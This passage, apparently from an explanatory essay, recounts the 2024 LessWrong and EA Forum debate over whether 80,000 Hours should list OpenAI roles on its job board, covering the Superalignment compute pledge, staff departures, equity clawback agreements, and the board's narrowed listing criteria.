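# The 2024 dispute over OpenAI roles on the 80,000 Hours job board

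## The job board and the OpenAI events of May 2024

In the July 2024 forum post *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon asked the careers organisation 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The job board's manager replied that 80,000 Hours had lost confidence in OpenAI on safety but would keep listing a narrower set of OpenAI roles, in information security and direct safety work. The board still listed 28 open roles at OpenAI in November 2026.

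The exchange took place on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. The EA Forum serves effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. 80,000 Hours grew out of that movement. Many readers of both sites think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. For them, a job at OpenAI might reduce that danger or add to it, and a careers adviser that lists such jobs has to take some view on which is more likely.

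### How the job board works

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free advice on careers aimed at the world's most pressing problems. According to its page *Work with us*, it now focuses on making the transition to advanced AI go well, more than 10 million people have read its work, and more than 3,000 have reported changing their career plans significantly because of it. Those totals cover its articles, podcast and one-to-one advice as well as the job board, so they don't show how many people the board reached in 2024. Raemon singled out the board because it seemed to be the largest channel from EA into jobs.

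The board is a public list of vacancies, most of them at other organisations. According to the 80,000 Hours FAQ, staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a set list of employers, and they also hear of roles from experts, colleagues and outsiders. They then decide which roles to publish. They normally look at the details for less than a minute if they know the employer and the type of role, but otherwise they often take longer and sometimes consult someone who knows the field. Readers click through from a listing to apply with the employer.

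Staff also rate the roles, and the ratings affect what a reader sees first. One of the sorting options, "Recent Ranked", gives each role a score of

1000 × (r + 1) / d^1.8

where r is the staff rating and d is the number of working days since publication. A second option, "Ranked", lowers the exponent to 1.1. By the tenth working day the first formula cuts a role's score to about a sixtieth of its starting value and the second to about a thirteenth, so a high rating keeps a role near the top for longer under "Ranked". The board is therefore a long way from a plain feed of everything employers post. Each listing reflects somebody's choice, even if the choice took less than a minute.

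80,000 Hours gives two reasons for listing a role, and both apply to many roles. The person who takes the role could contribute directly to solving a key global problem, or could build career capital, meaning the skills, experience, connections and credentials that let a person do more good later. 80,000 Hours expects career capital to be a main benefit of junior roles. The board's manager gave the same two reasons in a 2024 reply to Raemon.

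Neither reason requires the employer to do good overall. In the FAQ, 80,000 Hours argues that some people at a large organisation do good work while others do bad work, and that a role at a harmful organisation can still be worth taking because the work itself helps, because it teaches useful skills, or because the person might make the organisation less harmful. However, 80,000 Hours advises against jobs that do serious harm directly, even when the person hopes they will lead to a greater good, and in a close call it prefers an employer whose overall effect is positive. It also warns that working somewhere harmful can change a person's values or signal support for the harmful work.

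The manager already had a fairly low opinion of OpenAI and agreed with Raemon that the company had shown "a significant level of manipulativeness", but that did not settle whether its vacancies belonged on the board. The manager and Raemon were both reacting to events from July 2023 to May 2024.

### The Superalignment team and its 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher. OpenAI said in the announcement that it had no way to steer such a system or to stop it "going rogue". It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and researchers need it to test ideas on large models.

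The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received close to the promised share. The team got a far smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed each quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but the sources said executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published one notable set of experiments, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious plans.

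Kahn's anonymous sources disagreed about the timing. Five said the trouble grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence inside the company. Another said the shortage went back to the team's beginnings. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment.

The promise was also ambiguous. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant an even share each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the second reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 without breaking its promise.

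OpenAI later relied on a different ambiguity, over whether the pledge covered one team or the whole company. In the summer of 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman to ask what OpenAI was doing to honour the pledge and, if it did not plan to honour it, what share of compute safety research was getting. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered on 31 July that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company. Altman repeated the point the next day in a post that NDTV reproduced, putting the figure at "at least 20% of the computing resources" for safety "across the entire company".

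The July 2023 wording partly supports that answer. OpenAI had dedicated the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and had written that it expected many teams to contribute. But it had also described the new team as its chief research bet on that problem, which is hard to reconcile with turning down the team's requests for chips. "Safety efforts" is also a much wider category than superintelligence alignment, and includes ordinary work on current products. Altman also left out that the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, which made it sound larger than it was. Kwon gave no figure in that answer for the compute the Superalignment team had received. Kahn's reporting remains the best evidence on that question, and it suggests that OpenAI broke the spirit of its promise, though perhaps not yet the letter.

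### The departures of Leike and Kokotajlo

Sutskever and Leike resigned in the middle of May 2024. On 17 May Leike explained why in a series of posts on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research (Goldman 2024). OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining members, about 25 people, within the company. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, later that month.

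Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike publicly and agreed that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They described an approach that put more weight on rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was then building, and less on theoretical work towards controlling much stronger ones. That strategy is defensible, but it differs from the one OpenAI had announced ten months earlier.

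Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had quit in April. He told Vox he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". The company's stated goal is to build AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks. In June Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies and accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the charge came with little detail. The one specific complaint was about Microsoft. Some employees believed it had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record.

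More people left OpenAI after Raemon's post, and by late August 2024 Fortune (2024) had listed eight further departures, including the cofounder John Schulman. Researchers in this field change employers often, so a resignation without a stated reason is weak evidence. The critics based their case mainly on the two people who had given their reasons for leaving.

OpenAI later closed another of its safety teams, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Rosie Campbell, a former member of the team, testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that managers had told her at the end of 2024 that they were dissolving it. The Mendocino Voice (2026), reporting her testimony, also dates the end of the Superalignment team to the same time. That is probably an error in the testimony or the report, since journalists had reported that team's dissolution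 in May 2024.

### The nondisparagement agreements

Former employees may have complained little in public because they had signed away the right to do so. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, in a report quoted by Willison (2024). The exit contract barred departing staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the restriction existed.

OpenAI enforced the exit contract through equity. Like many technology companies, it paid its staff partly in a stake in the business, which "vests", or becomes the employee's own, over time. An employee of some years might hold vested equity worth millions of dollars. Anyone who refused to sign the contract, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused to sign anyway, and the arrangement became public afterward.

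Altman responded within a day or so. In a statement reprinted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, called the provision a genuine embarrassment, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Piper then obtained a large set of company documents. According to Gizmodo's summary of her findings, OpenAI had in some cases given people a week to sign or forfeit their equity, and Altman and Kwon had reportedly signed some of the documents containing the clawback terms. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had reportedly signed the nondisclosure agreement. The signatures make Altman's professed ignorance harder to accept, though executives do sign papers they haven't read closely. If that is what happened, he approved a power to confiscate employees'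 vested equity without noticing it.

On 23 May OpenAI withdrew the terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI promised to remove the language from future exit contracts and released former staff from the old obligation "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning the company had also promised not to criticise them. Kwon apologised for the distress. Bloomberg reported that a majority of past employees were released.

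That removed the direct threat, but former employees could still be shut out of share sales. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could usually sell their equity only at sales the company arranged, and anyone excluded from those sales could be left with valuable equity they couldn't sell. The senators asked OpenAI to give up any power to exclude critics in this way. Kwon repeated the existing pledge not to cancel equity, which did not answer their request. He also told the senators, NDTV reported, that OpenAI would not enforce nondisparagement agreements except in specific cases.

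The agreements also made OpenAI harder to judge from outside. Before May 2024, an adviser could have taken the silence of former safety staff as mildly reassuring, but afterwards it meant very little. Raemon drew the same conclusion about an earlier wave of safety researchers who had left without public complaint. Some of Kahn's sources said they stayed anonymous partly because they feared losing their equity.

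### Toner's account of Altman and the board

The oldest grievance dates from 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Staff and investors rebelled, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, including Helen Toner, lost their seats.

Toner gave details in May 2024, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given it false information about the company's formal safety processes. She also said that, after she published a research paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress who wrote to Altman that year, quoted former directors as accusing him of "withholding information"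 and misrepresenting events at the company.

The Musk trial, held in Oakland in the spring of 2026, added sworn testimony from several other people to this account, which a sceptic in the summer of 2024 could still have treated as one side of a boardroom quarrel. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 that described a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. Sutskever later signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and told the court he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Tasha McCauley, another former director, spoke of "real doubts" about whether the board could trust what Altman told it.

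Murati's evidence came closest to Toner's complaint about safety processes. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a video deposition in which Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati and Musk both now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, so neither was neutral in the case.

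Altman denied being dishonest, testifying that "I was not trying to deceive the board", and attributed some of the trouble to misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found for OpenAI and its executives on 18 May 2026, and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict rested on the statute of limitations, which had expired before Musk sued, and did not settle whether Altman had been candid.

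## Whether advertising OpenAI jobs does good or harm

When Raemon posted on 3 July 2024, almost two years before the trial testimony, he thought the public record already justified removing all OpenAI's vacancies from the job board. He gave four reasons: OpenAI's failure to give the Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, the nondisparagement agreements, Toner's account of Altman's dealings with the board of directors, and the view of several former employees that OpenAI's safety culture was not on track to handle AGI. Some of those employees had spoken to him only in private, so readers could not check that part of his case.

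### Who can do useful work at OpenAI

Raemon objected to supplying OpenAI with free recruits and a good name, but he thought some people could do good there and that it was probably worth keeping up some kind of diplomatic relationship with the company. He also didn't mind 80,000 Hours publishing long articles on whether to work at an AI company, although he disagreed with its existing one, because such articles at least set out the considerations, while a job advert just sends people to the employer.

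His reason was that useful work at OpenAI takes unusual skill and inside knowledge. He thought an employee must get along with the leadership without adopting its outlook, and must distinguish research that specifically reduces the risk of extinction from research that mainly makes the next model more capable. In the comments, he guessed that the question was only worth discussing for people at about the 99.5th percentile of effective altruists, and that such people don't get most of their job leads from a job board.

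He gave no evidence for that number, but 80,000 Hours has a similar worry. Its career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) says the people best suited to companies building the most capable AI models understand the risks very well, keep questioning the effect of their own work, resist social pressure better than average and can afford to quit. Like the FAQ, the review warns that a workplace can change a person's views for the worse. Elizabeth, another commenter on the LessWrong copy of Raemon's post, told one secondhand story that fits this warning. After thinking hard, a friend had concluded that their work at OpenAI was good alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend), but a few months after quitting, the friend was aghast at concerns they had earlier dismissed.

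An advert can't test for any of these qualities. *OpenAI*, the company's page on the 80,000 Hours job board, does invite anyone who gets an offer to contact 80,000 Hours for careers advice, but by then they have a large salary to turn down.

Raemon's argument about skill and context is weaker for information security roles, because a good security engineer can protect a model from theft even if the company's safety culture is poor. Raemon found this "somewhat plausible" but would still have delisted the roles. He had come to see OpenAI as an opponent that had exploited the EA community, and he thought the community should respond with pressure and leave OpenAI to find its own security staff. He admitted that he had no decisive argument for this stance, and he stopped pressing the point after the board manager replied.

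### Raemon's conditions for restoring OpenAI's standing

Raemon wanted OpenAI to have some way to regain trust, but he no longer believed its promises. He would be reassured only by sacrifices that OpenAI would be very unlikely to make if it were merely using safety-minded people for their reputation. A new team like Superalignment would not count, and neither would a commitment to take part in regulation based on safety tests, because he expected the company to do the minimum needed to look good.

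Raemon would reassess OpenAI if Altman really left, but an apology from Altman would do little to change his view. Raemon would also take some notice, though only enough to look again, if Greg Brockman, other senior leaders or new board members acknowledged the broken commitments and the manipulation, acted to hold Altman accountable, and explained what technical evidence would make them change their plans for building larger models.

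He wrote that 80,000 Hours shouldn't advertise jobs at Anthropic either, though the case was less clear. Later in the same post, he guessed that a listing with an explicit disclaimer made sense for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The two statements aren't quite consistent, and he left the matter for another post.

The next day he qualified his appeal to Leike and Kokotajlo, the best-known people he had cited. He said he would not bet that they wanted everyone else to leave OpenAI, and would bet only weakly that they wanted the adverts, as then worded, taken down. He also knew someone who had left with mixed feelings, and a couple of people he respected who still worked there. The resignations are therefore good evidence about conditions inside OpenAI but much weaker evidence about what a job board should do.

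### Alice and Bob

Even if some people could do good at OpenAI, a listing helps only if it changes what one of them does. Elizabeth made this point on 4 July with two imagined readers. Alice learns about OpenAI jobs only from the 80,000 Hours board. OpenAI is the most publicised AI company in the world, so Elizabeth took Alice's ignorance as a sign that she would contribute nothing to safety. Bob already knows about OpenAI and can't decide whether to apply. The listing might persuade him to, mainly because the good reputation of 80,000 Hours makes the job look better. Elizabeth then asked the board's manager to describe someone who would do good work in the role and who needed the listing to get there.

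The argument about Alice depends on the assumption that anyone who knows about a company also knows about its vacancies. Plenty of capable researchers had heard of OpenAI in 2024 without checking its careers page every week, and a job board can alert them to a particular opening. Still, people qualified for safety research at OpenAI probably follow the company fairly closely, so the board can't be adding many such applicants. Elizabeth later excluded infosec roles from her question, because a security specialist might never think of applying to OpenAI. The infosec listings, which Raemon found hardest to argue against, are therefore the most likely to produce a useful extra hire.

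Bob's case is more awkward for both sides. His hesitation about OpenAI in the summer of 2024 might be a sign of the vigilance that 80,000 Hours wants in people who work there, in which case he could be a better hire than a keener applicant. But if the 80,000 Hours name reassures him, the listing has weakened the caution that made him suitable.

It also matters what Bob would have done instead. Elizabeth thought a person was much more likely to end up advancing AI capabilities at OpenAI than as an independent researcher on a grant, and probably more likely than in academia, partly because both of those settings put less pressure on people to produce anything. She was less sure about Anthropic, but had the impression that it had more people with good research vision for a newcomer to support. JackM, a commenter on the EA Forum, thought the expected value was probably lower almost anywhere else,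 because success in changing OpenAI "could mean everything". Bob's choice depends on these judgments, all of which are impressions.

Jeff Kaufman, a regular writer on the EA Forum, had defended listing good roles at harmful organisations. When Elizabeth asked him whose plans would change for the better, he conceded that he would not object to dropping OpenAI's safety roles if the reason was that the right people already knew about them. On 12 July he added that he wasn't convinced anyone fitted her description. But he thought that if the right people already knew, the listing did little harm or good.

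That conclusion depends on how readers understand the board. Kaufman thinks a listing should mean that, on some plausible view of the world, the job could be among the best available for the right person. He said he would change his mind if many readers turned out to be new to EA, paid little attention to disclaimers, and took a listing to mean that whoever got the job would do a lot of good. He would then split the board, showing by default the jobs that are good for anyone who gets them and requiring a click to see those that need careful thought about fit.

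### Replaceability

JackM objected to delisting for a different reason, arguing that OpenAI would fill its posts whether or not 80,000 Hours advertised them, and that there were so many talented machine learning researchers that delisting would make little difference to the company. If somebody was going to do the job, JackM thought it was better for that person to care about safety. This argument is based on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same job if you hadn't taken it.

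Raemon accepted that candidates were largely replaceable, so he expected one more person joining OpenAI to have a nearly neutral effect, though a slightly harmful one. He thought OpenAI was good at hiring competent people and steering them into work on capabilities, so an offer was evidence that the person would do that work a little better than the next candidate. JackM answered that OpenAI would hire somebody able in any case, so the only open question was whether that person also cared about safety. Raemon thought that caring about safety was nowhere near enough to withstand the pressure at OpenAI.

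80,000 Hours agrees with Raemon on the general point. In its career review, it says that "someone else would do it" is a fairly weak excuse for doing harmful work. Hiring is imperfect, but a person who gets an offer has reason to think they would do the work better than the runner-up, so they would probably do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent, so an extra candidate probably increases the total amount of work done. 80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor, and that common-sense morality weighs against doing harmful work yourself even if someone else would.

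The board's manager later said that 80,000 Hours would not post a role it considered harmful in the hope that a reader would do less damage than somebody else, because suggesting this to a stranger was too morally fraught. 80,000 Hours therefore has to justify the OpenAI listings by arguing that the work itself is good.

If the work is good, the career review's reasoning supports the listings, since a successful candidate who is slightly better than the runner-up will do slightly more good. Replaceability makes the effect of a hire smaller but doesn't determine whether it helps or harms. Nobody in the thread attempted a full calculation, which would also have to include what the runner-up does after being turned down and what the successful candidate gave up to take the job.

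An anonymous adviser quoted in a note to the review makes a related argument. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person working on capabilities adds about 1/6,000 to the field, while the skills that person gains could matter much more to safety later. 80,000 Hours is wary of such reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical actions, but does not say it is always wrong. The adviser made an exception for big actors such as large AI labs and funders. A job board might also belong in that group, depending on how many people's career choices it changes.

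### Users and placements

According to 80,000 Hours (2025), the job board published 1,820 vacancies in 2020 and 5,498 in 2024, the year of the dispute, while clicks on them rose from 146,532 to 961,519. The organisation knew of 142 people who got opportunities in 2024 that they had found on the board, including volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. It thinks the true number may be up to three times as high. That is about one known placement for every 6,800 clicks, or one for every 2,300 if the true number is three times the known count.

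Employers value applicants from the job board. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, covering the second half of 2025, reports a survey of 91 organisations that found around 181 new placements. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people from the board made up about 20.8% of the top candidates, although the number of weaker applicants had also grown since 2024. These results are some evidence against the idea that good candidates don't need a job board, but they may not apply to OpenAI, which is far better known than most employers.

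Most of the board's users are interested in AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board*, published in July 2026, the manager reported that roughly 88% of users since the organisation's shift towards AI in 2025 had clicked only or mostly on AI-related roles. Another 4% had clicked on a balance of AI and other roles, and 8% only or mostly on other roles. Staff had been giving AI roles more prominence during that time, which may account for some of the 88%. The figure also doesn't answer Kaufman's question, because a newcomer and a veteran researcher can click on the same advert. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved in EA, which suggests that the organisation as a whole reaches a lot of newcomers, but nobody has published a comparable figure for the job board.

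80,000 Hours says on its donation page that people have found roles at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic through the board, without saying how many. It also reports around 240,000 clicks through to AI safety and policy roles in 2024, but that figure covers every employer in the field.

Elizabeth wanted to know whether people who found OpenAI jobs through the board would have found them anyway, and even an exact count of hires wouldn't show that. It also wouldn't show how good the runner-up was, or whether the person hired stayed in safety work. 80,000 Hours applies a stricter test to its headhunting service, where it counted 15 cases in 2025 in which a search led someone to take a role that they probably wouldn't otherwise have filled. In those cases, the candidate hadn't applied by another route and the employer wasn't already considering them. Applying the same test to OpenAI hires from the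 board would at least show whether anyone like Alice exists.

### Whether delisting would put pressure on OpenAI

The other arguments for delisting do not depend on who gets hired. Ben Millwood, who was broadly content with 80,000 Hours' approach, asked how much leverage the EA community had. He imagined that hardly anyone at OpenAI would be much troubled by the decision, and said that in the manager's place he would do whatever had the best direct consequences.

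Raemon agreed that the community had no bargaining power and that OpenAI probably didn't care about the relationship. He had set out conditions for a return to good standing partly to show people with other views that he was being fair, and partly because he might have misjudged how hostile the situation was. He still thought the indirect effects on how the community reasons about AI mattered.

This concession weakens the case against the infosec listings. Raemon had accepted that the work might well be useful, and he wanted to withhold it to put pressure on OpenAI. If OpenAI would not feel that pressure, delisting the roles gives up a possible benefit for very little. Chris Leong, another commenter, suggested that a public commitment by AI safety societies at elite universities would probably have more influence than a decision by 80,000 Hours. But he doubted there was any request that OpenAI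 might plausibly grant while Altman was in charge.

### Pay as a reason to exclude an employer

Elizabeth also argued that a job board shouldn't host any company that had held its employees' earned pay hostage, whatever the effect on safety. On LessWrong, she said OpenAI's equity clawbacks were enough to disqualify it.

Kaufman replied that an employer can treat staff badly and still offer very valuable work, especially if applicants know what they are getting into. He would not automatically rule out a crucial government job that paid too little to live on comfortably, or graduate study, where supervisors often have far more power over students than a corporate boss has over employees. Elizabeth answered that low pay is visible from the start, whereas OpenAI had misled people about material facts of the job, so an applicant couldn't trust it to keep any deal. Kaufman considered this a serious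 mark against the company but not an absolute bar. Elizabeth then accepted that the dishonesty didn't entirely rule out working there, and said that whether the board should list the jobs depended on its exact purpose.

Kaufman's argument is the stronger one as a general rule. But OpenAI's threat was more closely tied to the work's impact than his examples were. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out in the EA Forum thread that the agreements hurt outsiders as well as staff. A safety researcher who can't speak freely after leaving also loses one of the main ways to be useful. New recruits in July 2024 no longer faced those agreements, but they still had to decide how far to trust the company that wrote them.

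### Stigmatising the whole industry

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, thought the other commenters were overcomplicating a simple matter. On 12 July he wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and even Anthropic were all pushing recklessly towards AGI, and that effective altruists should denounce the companies and discourage people from working for them. He thought a decade of trying to influence AI companies from the inside had failed and that regulation was probably too slow. He argued that stigma could cut the industry's funding and supply of talent by making the work embarrassing, but only if the community condemned that work without exceptions, and that advertising even a few safety jobs would weaken the message.

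A LessWrong commenter took a similar position for a different reason, saying it was more important to restrict the number of researchers available to AI companies than to add people who call themselves alignment researchers, because the companies can use most of what alignment research produces. Another asked whether 80,000 Hours would advertise an environmental manager's job at British Petroleum, where the manager might do real good locally while improving the company's reputation and easing the pressure for regulation. A third replied that advertising the oil job was not obviously wrong either, but guessed that recommending such roles was bad policy in both industries.

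Miller's plan needs many people to act together, and he gave no evidence that a movement the size of EA could make AI work shameful. Removing a few dozen adverts from one job board would do little to help. He also treats all the companies alike, which gives people little reason to join him if they think a careful developer could make AI safer, as 80,000 Hours thinks possible. If Miller is right that no such developer exists, Raemon's proposal was too narrow, and 80,000 Hours should have dropped Anthropic and DeepMind along with OpenAI.

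## How 80,000 Hours chooses which OpenAI roles to list

80,000 Hours tries to pick out the roles at AI companies that help, and does not accept Miller's view that every job at these companies makes things worse. It has become much stricter since 2023 about which OpenAI vacancies it lists. In May 2023, its OpenAI listings included a job in IT support.

### The listings before May 2024

That month Remmelt, a writer on the EA Forum, emailed 80,000 Hours staff about the OpenAI and Anthropic jobs that the board listed under AI safety. He thought several of them had little to do with safety. The OpenAI vacancies included a support engineer to look after the company's Macs and local network, and a full-stack software engineer to build and deploy AI products. At Anthropic he picked out a technical product manager and a "Prompt Engineer and Librarian", who would work out and document the best ways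 to instruct the company's models for customers' tasks.

Remmelt had a different worry about the jobs that did involve safety. He thought the companies would use their alignment work to look responsible, which would help them avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers. He called this "align-washing". Most people in the later dispute called it "safety-washing" and used the term more broadly, for presenting ordinary product or capabilities work as safety work.

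Staff removed one listing, a full-stack engineering job on OpenAI's human data team, because it looked like it might be more focused on capabilities than the version they had originally received. Remmelt made his complaint public in February 2024, when the board still listed IT support, product and general software engineering jobs at the AI companies. Staff again removed one listing, Anthropic's prompt engineer role, which they now thought fell below their standard. That July, in a recap under Raemon's post, Remmelt asked why staff hadn't double-checked these jobs before he complained.

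Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 80,000 Hours career review on AI companies, defended the policy in February 2024. He said that working at an AI lab could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing the jobs. The 2023 version of his review had made the same case, arguing that leading labs were fast-growing, high-performing organisations where employees could build career capital by learning a lot about getting things done, gaining a respected credential and meeting impressive people. Remmelt answered that such employees would also be helping the company to scale commercially.

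Hilton's argument could justify the IT support job if the person later used the skills and contacts for something better. But it could also justify almost any job at a successful company, so it does little to help decide which jobs to leave out. In his review, Hilton had also called the distinction between capabilities and safety research "extremely fuzzy" and argued that some capabilities work might reduce risk. Within months of his reply, 80,000 Hours was relying on that distinction to decide which OpenAI jobs to list.

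### The cut to security and direct safety work

Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, replied to Raemon within two hours on 3 July 2024. He said 80,000 Hours had tightened its OpenAI listings before Raemon's post, after the news stories about the company. According to Barnes, the board used to list roles that seemed "more tangentially safety-related", but now posted only infosec roles and direct safety work, a small percentage of the jobs OpenAI advertised.

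Remmelt objected that this description left out part of the old policy, and quoted Hilton's defence of non-safety roles as proof. He was right, since looking after office laptops is hard to call even tangentially safety-related, and the board had listed some jobs for their career capital alone. 80,000 Hours had therefore changed its policy more than Barnes's reply suggested. Remmelt was not much reassured because the change came three years after the first safety researchers left OpenAI, and the board still listed 33 jobs at Anthropic.

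Barnes gave a separate reason for each kind of role that remained. For information security roles, he argued that even a reckless company with no interest in preventing extinction would want to keep its models from leaking to competitors, and 80,000 Hours thinks the world is better off if they don't leak. Barnes did not discuss the fact that security staff also protect OpenAI's commercial lead, but his argument doesn't require trusting the company.

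His case for the safety roles was weaker. He thought they still offered a chance to do very important work, even if the people in them lacked political power and their work had lower priority than capabilities work. He didn't explain how research helps if the company can ignore it.

A commenter on Remmelt's February post had suggested some answers to that question. Safety researchers with no real influence can still keep track of what a leading lab is doing, and capabilities researchers may take the risks more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who is worried. An employee can also leave a paper trail of concerns or blow the whistle, and will already be in place if the company's politics change. Remmelt thought the case depended on whether anyone would blow the whistle. If employees only talked to colleagues about the danger, he couldn't see when they would start to resist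 it. OpenAI's exit contracts, exposed three months later, gave his doubt some support.

### The advert for an alignment researcher

Raemon's answer focused on the safety roles. He cited a vacancy then on the board for a researcher in Alignment Science and asked Barnes how 80,000 Hours would recognise a fake safety role, since OpenAI presumably couldn't get a role listed just by putting "Alignment Science" in the title.

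Most of the duties OpenAI listed could have come from any machine learning job. The researcher would write efficient training code, run experiments to find out which changes were real improvements, and build tools for managing data from human workers. One duty, "designing novel approaches for using LLMs in alignment research", mentioned alignment (LLMs are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT). The qualities OpenAI wanted included a desire to keep powerful AI under human control and to "push the frontiers" of what language models could accomplish.

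Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that the role was a capabilities job with "token lip service to alignment". The one duty that mentioned alignment didn't reassure him, because he doubted that OpenAI meant anything important by the word. The company had later coined "superalignment" for work closer to what "alignment" had originally meant. In the LessWrong thread, he gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. OpenAI had developed it partly as alignment research, but Raemon thought the people working on it had probably hastened ChatGPT's release, which he considered harmful.

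He also thought a fake safety job would harm the person who took it by giving them a distorted idea of what AI safety is and making them a worse researcher. If so, the job wouldn't provide much career capital either, and 80,000 Hours would lose its second reason for listing it.

Barnes replied on 4 July that the board left out some safety-sounding OpenAI roles because staff were not confident that they were really about safety. For this role, he relied on the team description at the top of the advert. OpenAI wrote there that Alignment Science worked on ways to make AI systems "reliably follow human intent" even when people could no longer supervise them directly. Given that aim, he thought the duties looked fine.

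This is a reasonable way to read a job advert. A researcher testing a method for supervising very capable models would need training code and human data, just like a researcher improving a chatbot, so a reader can't tell the two jobs apart by their duties and has to look at the team's purpose. But Barnes's description of that purpose also came from OpenAI.

### Barnes's two tests

Barnes said he had been moving towards judging OpenAI's safety work by team, and gave his view of three.

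- He was excited for people to join Alignment Science, but would change his mind if the research it released didn't match its description.
- He still thought it was good for people to work on Preparedness, whose job was to identify, track and prepare for catastrophic risks from the most capable models.
- He was less sure about Safety Systems. Some of its work he definitely wanted done, such as detecting unknown kinds of harm and attacking models to discover new ways they could fail. But he saw an extra risk that its safety work would blend into product work, and thought the board might need to be more selective about its roles.

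Raemon asked how likely a role would have to be fake before the board dropped it, and suggested that putting the chance of being misled below 10% would be hard to justify. Barnes didn't feel confident giving a probability. He said it would count against listing a team's roles if the team published no relevant safety research within "something like a year" or changed its stated goal to focus less on safety. He accepted that the teams might be short of resources but did not expect their descriptions to be "straightforward lies".

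Raemon thought OpenAI had already lost that trust by breaking its promise of compute to the Superalignment team. He also cited the company's changed rules on military use, but withdrew the point after Habryka objected that OpenAI had never promised not to work with armed forces.

Raemon also thought it was too simple to ask whether OpenAI was lying. A team studying today's models might be learning things that would help control much stronger ones later, might sincerely but wrongly believe it was, or might be calling the work alignment for good publicity. These cases look much alike from outside, and he wanted 80,000 Hours to form its own view of which was happening before recommending the jobs.

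Barnes's first test goes some way towards this, because outsiders can read and judge published research. But it is slow. A person could take a job in July 2024 and spend a year on a team before the board had grounds to stop listing the team's roles. The second test is much weaker, because a company that wanted to mislead applicants would leave the safety language in its job descriptions. The test can only identify teams that are open about their change of direction.

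Neither test measures whether a new employee will have what they need to do the work. Rebecca, a commenter on the EA Forum, pointed out that listing a role implies some confidence that an outsider can do it well. She thought that person would be very surprised to learn that politics and a lack of resources had stopped people in similar roles from doing their jobs. A technical researcher in that position would struggle to build even career capital, and might learn more about forming alliances than about AI. The Superalignment team had published research, and nobody doubted its stated goal, so it would probably have passed both tests until OpenAI dissolved it.

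### Safety-washing and the odds of a real safety job

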